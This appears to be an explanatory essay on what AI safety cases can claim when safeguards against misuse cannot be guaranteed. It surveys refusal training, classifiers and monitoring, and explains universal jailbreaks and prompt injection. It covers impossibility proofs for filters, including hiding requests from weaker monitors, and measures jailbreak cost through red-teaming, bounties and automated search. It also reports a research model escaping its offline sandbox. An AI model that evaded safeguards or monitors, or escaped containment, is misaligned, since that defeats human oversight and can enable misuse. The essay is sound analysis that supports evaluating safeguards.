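# What a safety case can claim when attack resistance cannot be guaranteed

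## Safety cases and the safeguards they depend on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and developers of self-driving cars write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to switch a system on or put it on sale. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer typically writes the case, someone else, such as an outside auditor, reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they have a convincing argument that it isn't.

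Buhl and colleagues recount that safety cases arose in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Safety assurance in those industries had meant following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about what might go wrong in its own plant. In a safety case, compliance with a standard and testing with the best available methods are both useful evidence, but the developer still has to explain why they together show that the system is safe enough.

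The argument is a tree in which sub-claims together imply one top claim, and evidence supports each sub-claim. A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, would make one of the claims fail.

In a safety case for a simplified reactor, the top claim is that the reactor will shut down whenever its core gets too hot. The sub-claims are that at least one of two temperature sensors will register the heat, that the signal will release the control rods, and that the rods will fall into the core even if the power is out. The evidence consists of test records for the sensors and drop tests for the rods. If each sensor misses one overheating event in 100 (an invented figure) and the two fail independently, both will miss the same event only once in 10,000. If an inspector then finds that both sensors came from the same faulty batch, that finding is a defeater. The test records are still accurate, but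 the operator can no longer assume that the sensors fail independently, and both could miss the same event as often as once in 100. The operator can buy a sensor from another maker or weaken the claim.

A case also has a scope, meaning the conditions under which its argument holds. If the operator changes the fuel or the cooling system, the case lapses until someone checks it again.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics have long complained that weak cases give false comfort, because good ones are hard to write and review.

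### How the idea reached frontier AI

Two papers from 2024 did much to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that engineers use to trace how the failure of one part spreads through a machine. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the ordinary software around them and the staff who review flagged outputs. It then replaces the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes that must not happen, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model. Next, it divides the system into subsystems, such as one model plus the program that monitors its answers. It assesses whether each subsystem could cause one of the listed outcomes alone, and finally whether several could do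 so together.

Clymer and colleagues also sorted the arguments a developer might use into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could cause one if left unrestricted, but that the measures around it prevent this. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model's consistently good behavior, and a deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisors that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in that order as models grew stronger.

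Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability case for a hypothetical system open to anyone with a free online account. Experts agree on a set of capability red lines, and the developer offers test results, reports from outside red teams (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and forecasts of how far users might improve the model after release. The sketch allows for one year of such improvements, after which the developer must write a new case. They count risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Clymer and colleagues give an example threshold of 0.1 percent over the whole period of deployment, for catastrophes of roughly similar size. If that period is a year, their figure allows 10,000 times as much risk. Both numbers are only illustrations, but they are so far apart that the choice of threshold determines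 what evidence could be enough.

Developers could at first argue that their models were safe because they were not capable of enabling severe harm. In the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that this was about to change. OpenAI now rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical risk, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It may release a model at that level only once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. To judge whether they have, its staff compile a Safeguards Report. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the report must include every route to severe harm that the company has identified, the safeguards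 against each, and details of how well those safeguards work. The report amounts to most of a safety case, though it is not called one, and it depends mainly on showing that the safeguards work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, concerns training rather than public release. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a standard that OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" and doesn't claim to have fully met. Its early guidelines, which it expects to change as it learns more, cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted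 against its developers' intentions.

The reason it gives for falling short of aviation and nuclear power is the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is a fair point, because a second reactor of the same design behaves much like the first, so evidence accumulates, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that nobody tested for in the old one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), draw on the older discipline of safety assurance and think AI safety cases also need better foundations.

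OpenAI's explanation leaves out a further difficulty, which matters more for a publicly released model. A temperature sensor wears out without anyone trying to defeat it, whereas people search for a single input that will get past an AI system's safeguards, and try again when they fail. Clymer and colleagues describe a defeater of this sort, in which evaluators may put less effort into finding a way through than users collectively will after release.

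### The safeguards and the ways around them

A safeguard is any measure for stopping harmful use of an AI system. On a public assistant there are usually several, one behind another.

The innermost safeguard is refusal training. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, so the protection is in the same model that has the dangerous knowledge. The outer safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A developer can retrain or replace a classifier without changing the main model, so it is quicker to repair. The developer also has to choose how strict to make the classifier, and a strict one will block some students' ordinary questions about viruses.

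Account checks apply to the person rather than the text. A company may ask for proof of identity, keep some abilities for customers it has vetted, or ban an account after repeated violations. The last safeguard is later review, in which software and then staff look through suspicious conversations. Review on this scale has to start with checks that use little computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own research models. Lightweight detectors run constantly and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power, and the most serious alerts go to people. Even so, OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use. A company with a public assistant has the same reason to save its most intensive review for a small share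 of the traffic.

These measures act at different times. Refusal training and classifiers can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Later review often happens after the user has the answer, and a ban can only prevent further harmful answers.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and work for only one question or phrasing. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology, and is a much more serious problem for a safety case. Someone attempting a complicated and dangerous project needs many answers, and with narrow jailbreaks they have to keep finding new ones. An attacker only has to find a universal jailbreak once, and can then share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

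Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Account checks are of little use because the account belongs to the victim, who is an honest customer. Refusal training also helps less than it does against a request for help with a weapon, which is suspicious on its face. The user may give an instruction such as "forward this file" every day, and it is harmful only when it comes from an attacker.

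### Two deployments

Two invented deployments will serve as test cases from here on.

The public assistant is a chatbot open to anyone who creates an account. Without safeguards, its underlying model could help a novice build a biological weapon, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. The developer has added refusal training, classifiers, account checks and later review. The safety case needs a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, why, and with what skill, money and time. The main attacker here has no laboratory training, a modest budget and months to spare. The important measure is this person's uplift, which is how much the assistant raises their chance of causing harm. Successful misuse would be very rare but could kill thousands of people.

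The email agent works for one person at a time. It reads the owner's incoming mail, searches old messages and writes replies. Much of the incoming mail comes from strangers, and anyone who knows the owner's address can send text that the model will read. An attacker needs no account and can send the same message to thousands of people at almost no cost. The likely harms are smaller, such as a leaked contract or a fraudulent message in the owner's name, but they could happen often.

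The difference in scale affects what counts as safe enough. The email agent's developer could perhaps accept a handful of successful attacks a year if each did little damage and the owner could undo it. For the assistant, even one successful attack may be unacceptable, and a long record without any proves little because everybody expected them to be rare.

### Four claims about a safeguard

A developer who relies on safeguards has to put some claim about them into the safety case. There are four candidates, each stated here for one of the two deployments:

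- It cannot be broken: no message from a stranger, whatever its wording, can make the email agent send the owner's private mail to someone else.
- Breaking it costs too much: a novice who wants the public assistant's help with a biological weapon would have to spend more time, money or skill on getting past the safeguards than such a person has.
- A break will be caught in time: if someone does get past the assistant's safeguards, the developer will notice and cut off access before that person has collected enough answers to make a weapon.
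- A break does limited harm: even a stranger's message that takes full control of the email agent can produce nothing worse than a draft, which the owner must approve before it goes out.

These claims need different evidence. A claim that breaking the safeguards takes too much effort needs a measurement of how hard skilled people had to work to get through, and a reason to think that real attackers can't or won't do the same. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners worked through an argument of this type for a hypothetical assistant, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarizes it. To claim that it will catch a break in time, the developer has to know how quickly harm could follow and how quickly its staff respond. A claim that a break could do only limited harm, unlike the other two, doesn't have to consider the attacker's skill, provided that the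 limits are outside the model's control. In the email example, the approval step must be in ordinary software that the agent can't change. The owner must also read the drafts properly, so a bored owner who approves everything is a defeater.

The claims can support one another. EconoTimes reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access from an environment built to keep it offline. Monitors detected the breach, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In its account, OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

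Support of this kind is worth much less if a single weakness defeats both protections, as the bad batch of sensors did in the reactor. A jailbreak that gets past both the assistant and the program reviewing its conversations would invalidate the claims about cost and detection at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a safety case that multiplies the strengths of its safeguards has to show that it won't happen.

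If a developer could show that a safeguard cannot be broken, it would hardly need the other three claims. For the email agent, this would require a robustness guarantee, which is a proof that the system behaves correctly on every input an attacker is allowed to choose. In this deployment, the attacker can choose any email that a person or program could write.

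## Why resistance to every attack cannot be certified

The clearest examples of robustness guarantees come from image recognition. An attacker can often change the label a classifier gives a photograph by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier that works well on images with random noise added into one whose label provably stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the image.

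Their method takes a vote. A computer makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the photograph a little, the noise drowns out the alteration. The new batch of noisy copies looks much like the old one, so a large majority for "panda" can't become a minority. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

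R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, and p₂ is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance along the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

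Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "panda" and 10 percent "bear". Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. An attacker who keeps the total change just below R can alter one pixel by about 163 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or a thousand pixels by about 5 steps each. The answer will still be "panda", even if the attacker uses a method nobody has thought of yet.

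The computer can only estimate the two probabilities, so a small chance of error remains. With 100,000 noisy copies per photograph, Cohen and colleagues kept the chance of a wrong certificate to 0.1 percent. But the protection was modest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer for 49 percent of the test images, and their best for a radius of 3 did so for 12 percent. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognize, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67 percent for the first classifier to 44 percent for the second.

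### From pictures to text

Guaranteeing resistance to every attack requires a definition of what the attacker may do. For photographs, the definition limits how far the attacker may change the pixels, which works because a tiny change doesn't alter what the photograph shows. Text has no comparable measure. "Send the contract to Dana" and "Don't send the contract to Dana" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while a Finnish translation of the first sentence has the same meaning and may share only the name with it. Any limit on edits loose enough to allow the translation would also allow almost every other sentence of that length.

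The attacker's starting point is also different. Someone who tampers with a photograph alters an original that has a correct label, and the certificate applies to altered versions of that original. A stranger who writes to the email agent can compose a message from scratch. The agent's developer could perhaps certify that changing any three words of a known malicious message won't get it past the filter. Even though that certificate would be true, it would be nearly useless because the attacker would write a different message.

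A developer can guarantee attack resistance by giving up most of what makes a language model useful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that accepts and returns only pre-approved texts, so it can never give an unexpected answer. A public assistant restricted in this way would be little more than a searchable set of frequently asked questions.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

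Nobody has found a useful guarantee, but that doesn't prove one is impossible. Several groups have tried to prove that it is, starting from quite different assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The ill-behaved component has a weight α, which training can make very small. A prompt shifts the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have produced it. If α is above zero and the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, some prompt will bring the model's average behavior to within a margin ε of the bad component's. The number of sentences this takes is at most

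(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

where β measures how sharply the components differ in each sentence. For two behaviors in Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. Take β as 10 and ε as 0.1. With log(1/α) at 18, the bad component has a weight of about one in 66 million, and the formula gives 2.2 sentences. At 30 the weight is about one in 10 trillion, and the formula gives 3.4. Training that makes the behavior 160,000 times rarer therefore costs the attacker little more than one extra sentence.

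The theorem applies only if training cannot remove a behavior completely. Its proof also builds the prompt with access to the bad component. An outsider doesn't have that access, although an approximation of the component was good enough to change Llama 2's behavior within a few sentences. The behavior in that experiment was a personality trait, agreeableness, and the theorem concerns only the next sentence. A novice who wants help with a biological weapon needs long, accurate technical answers and has to get them past classifiers, which the theorem leaves out.

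Glukhov and colleagues instead apply Rice's theorem to filters. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property. A model that writes code can produce any program, so no filter can always tell harmful programs from harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to virus detection as a sign that the problem is also hard in practice.

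*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones, and proves that no guardrail can be both. A safety case needs only soundness, which is possible because a filter that blocks all programs is sound. But a guardrail that stops every dangerous program must also block some harmless ones. Anthropic openly makes this trade with its model Claude Fable 5. It says the model's classifiers deliberately block some harmless cybersecurity requests, and that it made this "safety margin" larger than on earlier models.

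Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem does hold for texts of limited length. An encrypted harmful text means the same as the original to anyone who can decrypt it, so a filter based on meaning should block both. But the filter cannot detect which codes the user can read. Any harmless text stands for a harmful one in some code, so a consistent filter must block everything or allow everything.

The theorem is correct, but it allows the user any code. If a code translates a soup recipe into instructions for a weapon, and the model had no part in choosing the recipe, the instructions came entirely from the code and the user has learned nothing from the model. Real attackers need a code that works when they don't know the answer in advance, and a developer can try to block text that its filter can't decode. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) draws a related distinction between a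 policy that depends on what the recipient can decode, as in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, and a policy that is a fixed set of texts. Glukhov and colleagues' more practical warning is that users may be able to combine individually harmless answers into something harmful. They recommend treating the whole matter as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

Filters also have to use much less computation than the models they guard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can hide harmful requests in prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take almost no time to make but a fixed, long time to solve. If a request is hidden in a puzzle that takes five seconds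 to solve, a model that can run for ten seconds can read it, but a filter limited to one second can't.

This holds for a model that Ball and colleagues built for the purpose, and they concede that its behavior may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses tend to appear in practice, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. That is a good reason to distrust any general recipe for building filters, though it doesn't show that a particular assistant has the weakness.

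Ball and colleagues' proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Anthropic has since built classifiers that do have access. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. When Anthropic announced the system, it said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak against it, but also acknowledged that jailbreaks had evolved to exploit weaknesses the company hadn't previously identified.

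The argument with the most official backing comes from Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompts will evade it, even when the model limits prompt length. The journal version, Vassilev (2026), appeared in May, and NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating.

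The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The statements it shows to be unprovable have the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", where the prompt is one that the policy already blocks. Such a statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and a filter can classify a prompt as harmful or harmless without determining that. Vassilev's theorem for unlimited prompts applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt.

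Vassilev makes two simpler, more convincing points. First, models now accept prompts so long that nobody could test every possible one, so testing alone can't prove that a model resists every attack. Second, the theorem doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, so defenders gain something by searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

Together, the proofs rule out several general methods of guaranteeing safety. They leave open whether a developer who understands one particular system well enough could guarantee its safety, but no developer has done so for a general-purpose assistant.

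### The record so far

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defenses in their originally reported tests, but those tests usually relied on a fixed list of old attacks or on weak automated ones. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defense, and more than 90 percent of the attacks then succeeded against most of the defenses. The attack success rate against one prompt injection defense rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. The best filter they tested still failed 71 percent of the time.

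An online competition with more than 500 participants also produced successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset of the tests, the automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded 100 percent of the time. Keeping a defense's design secret helped only a little. Against a defense that relied on such secrecy, the attack success rate was 76 percent when attackers didn't know how it worked and 95 percent when they did. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either, which should worry anyone who plans to multiply the strengths of separate safeguards.

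These rates don't carry over directly to the public assistant, because most of the 12 defenses were research proposals, and Nasr and colleagues mostly tested them one at a time, without account checks or bans. But the study does show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of robustness. They write that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust"; at best, an evaluation can show that a strong attempt to break the defense failed.

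Commercial systems have done better, but none has resisted every attack. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to CybersecAsia, AISI needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

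The effort required varied widely, however. In the *Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that one took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's testing, attributes such gains to investment in safeguards. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so a developer can't expect its models to become much harder to jailbreak just because they become more capable.

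International expert opinion has moved in the same direction. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out research priorities agreed among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. It describes models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities being released with safeguards that "can be consistently circumvented". Because incidents had shown that prevention alone was insufficient, the contributors added societal resilience, meaning preparation for misuse and failures, as a fourth pillar of safety research beside risk assessment, development and control. The document adds no new attack data. It doesn't call robust safeguards impossible, and it still lists better defenses among its priorities.

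In June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was off the market after a jailbreak, Axios wrote that perfect resistance "may be impossible", in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic has drafted a scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which suggests that it expects more of them. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find.

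### An attack can exist and still be expensive

On this evidence, a reviewer should reject the claim that the safeguards on either the public assistant or the email agent cannot be broken. The safeguards still have value, just as a combination lock does even though some combination opens it. A thief who tries every combination of a six-digit lock, at five seconds each, needs up to 58 days without sleep, and most thieves will give up or get caught long before that, though one who has been told the combination can open the lock in five seconds.

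None of the impossibility proofs gives the equivalent of those 58 days for a real product. Wolf and colleagues limit the length of the successful prompt, but that is little help in estimating how long an outsider would take to find it. A four-sentence prompt may be as hard to guess as a six-digit combination, or much harder. The attack in Ball and colleagues' construction takes little computation, but only against their specially built model.

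Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power and tested only whether each defense could withstand it. They would not call a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors could break it within 24 hours, because today's technology can't break encryption by sheer computation. That is the right standard for a robustness guarantee, but a safety case about a novice with a modest budget can use a lower one, because that person may not have both a day on a large cluster and the skill to use it.

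The lower standard suits the assistant better than the email agent. An attacker can reuse one working message against the email agent so often that the effort per victim is very small, even if the message was hard to find. The assistant has the same problem when a universal jailbreak is shared.

Cryptographers can support a claim about the effort an attack requires by calculating how many operations the best known attack on a cipher needs. Nobody can do this for a safeguard on a language model, where a new idea from one participant in a competition may undo months of work. The developer has to measure the effort instead, and the 12 defenses show how misleading the result can be when testers don't try hard enough.

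## Measuring what it costs to break a safeguard

Engineers describe a pump's reliability by its mean time to failure, say 10,000 hours, which a buyer can use without knowing how the pump works. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted a similar measure for security. The Orange Book, a US Defense Department standard of the time, ranked computer systems by their built-in safeguards. A higher rank suggested that a system was harder to break into, but it did not show how much harder, or guarantee that it was harder at all.

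Time doesn't work as the measure, because a system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with effort, by which they meant the money, working hours and skill that an attacker puts in, including any practice on other systems. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system is still unbroken after attackers have spent effort e. The developer of the public assistant could use it to state the average effort a break requires, or the chance that the safeguards survive 100 hours of attack.

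In the simplest version, every hour of attack is as likely to succeed as any other. Then R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average effort needed for a breach. If m is 100 hours, the safeguards have a 90 percent chance of surviving 10 hours of attack and a 37 percent chance of surviving 100. It makes no difference whether one person works for 100 hours or 100 people work for one hour each.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attackers fit this model. People try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as the ideas run out. They also learn from their own failures and other people's, which should raise that chance. These effects might cancel out, but nobody had the data to tell. Some systems might also withstand any amount of effort, while in others the first breach might make many more possible with almost no further effort.

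They suggested starting with systems that need only modest security, because attackers would break those often enough to provide data. They also proposed experiments in which "tame" attackers try to break into a system while researchers record the effort. Red-teaming an AI model is similar, though testers rarely record effort in a way that allows comparison.

### Hours and bounties

The most common unit of effort for breaking AI safeguards is an hour of an expert's time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a 40-fold increase between two models in the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse. According to Davies, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Models whose files anyone can download took about a fifteenth as much effort to break as closed ones.

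The effort needed to break a safeguard also depends on the type of request it covers. According to Davies, AISI needed about 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow category of biological requests, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer who quotes the 5 hours in a safety case has to limit the claim to that category.

Seven hours is a large improvement, but it isn't long. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the expert would cost $1,400. The main attacker in the public assistant's threat model has months to spare but no experience, and we can't infer from AISI's figure how long a novice would need, because only experts did the work. A novice might need several months, or might never succeed. To claim that novices can't break the safeguards, the developer would need to time some novices as well.

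The total number of hours testers spend on a model is less useful than the time it takes them to break a safeguard. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that more than 400 outside testers and experts had spent over 9,000 hours attacking OpenAI's GPT-5. That is about 22 hours each, spread across several topics including violent attack planning, prompt injection and bioweapons. The total is evidence that OpenAI took testing seriously, but a reviewer can't use it to work out how long any one break took.

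The total hours spent attacking a safeguard are more informative when every attacker has the same goal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, but that version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that refused fewer of them. After 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours, four had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers had found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in its newer classifiers after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

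These totals can't be used to rank the three systems. The newest has withstood the fewest hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but only because testers had spent less time on it. The trials also differed in their participants, questions and definition of success. The middle trial is the most useful for a safety case because it ended in a break, which gives some idea of how much effort a break takes.

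Bounties put a price on the same work. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in its first trial and paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who passed every level of its second. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several jailbreaks. The difference roughly indicates how much more OpenAI feared a universal jailbreak.

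A paid bounty shows that at least one person was able and willing to break the safeguard for that sum. An unclaimed bounty may mean that nobody could break it, or that those who could had better-paid work or preferred to keep the jailbreak. The prize also doesn't equal the cost of the labor. If somebody had won the full $15,000 in Anthropic's first trial, the company would have paid about $5 per hour of work across all participants. People accept those terms because they enjoy the challenge or want the recognition. A criminal buyer might have to offer much more, or might find someone who would do it for nothing out of conviction. As Littlewood and colleagues noted, a breach is worth a different amount to the attacker than to the system's owner, so a bounty based on what the developer stands to lose doesn't measure what an attacker would pay.

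### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

A third approach is to automate the search for jailbreaks and calculate what it costs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this in July 2026 for the flagship models of four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which a program can combine in more than 100 million ways. A person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks with about 15 minutes of searching, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

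The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The requests came from five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists had reviewed these. The other half were more general but openly harmful.

Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the team narrowed them down in three rounds, separately for each model and domain. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of all 72 (75 percent), the team's threshold for calling a jailbreak universal.

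An AI model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To check the grading, members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers and re-examined each disagreement without knowing which verdict was whose. The automated grader agreed with the final human labels 89 percent of the time. It counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

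Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, and argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. But it does affect which jailbreaks reach the 75 percent threshold. If the grader missed the same share of successes everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 75 percent of requests would score about 58 percent and wouldn't count. In biology the grader missed 20 of 60 real successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67 percent and fall below the threshold. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the test was least sensitive in biology, the domain that matters most for the public assistant.

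The results divided the models into two pairs:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per jailbreak found by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost to an attacker who screens first, by domain | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
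| Estimated cost to an attacker who doesn't screen, by domain | $719–$954 | $1,900–$6,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The first two rows count jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. The cost ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models. The random search therefore did not separate strong models from weak ones for a safety case about biological weapons. The expert-guided search also found none in biology against Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.3 had been vulnerable there two weeks earlier. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more vulnerable, so a developer can't apply one version's cost estimate to the next.

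Expert guidance raised the chance that a combination would be universal from 6.3 to 77 percent for Grok 4.5 (12-fold) and from 1.8 to 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro (26-fold). The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that the random search had exposed, since the success rates of the two approaches were strongly correlated across models and domains (0.93). Random search is therefore a good way to find where a model is weak, but it greatly understates how weak the model is against a skilled person. The expertise came from one red-teamer, and another might have done better or worse.

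The $58 and $278 in the table are simply the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop there, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to someone who tests combinations one at a time. This attacker first screens each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than 4. If it passes, the attacker confirms it with more requests, up to 103 in all, and stops at the first one that succeeds on at least 75 percent of them. The average cost is

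cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

The price of one attempt is c, which depends on the length of the text and what the company charges developers to use the model.

The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. Every combination gets 8, and the share s that passes the screen gets another 95. By a standard calculation, the total of 103 is the smallest sample that lets the attacker distinguish a jailbreak with an 85 percent success rate from one with 75 percent, with a 5 percent risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80 percent chance of recognizing the stronger.

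N is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the expected number that pass both the screen and the confirmation. W is a sum of probabilities, and a combination that worked less than half the time adds zero to it. N divided by W is the average number of combinations the attacker goes through before finding one that works.

D corrects for near-duplicates. If the successful combinations have no building blocks in common, D is 1. If ten combinations are equally good and each pair overlaps by half, D is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5.

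Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the screen, 20 of 1,000 are expected to be universal, and D is 1.5. The attacker tries 50 combinations, making an average of 17.5 attempts on each, and pays about $131 after the correction for duplicates. Skipping the screen and making 103 attempts on every combination would cost about $770. FAR.AI found a similar saving. Screening cut the median cost across the five domains from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5, and from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

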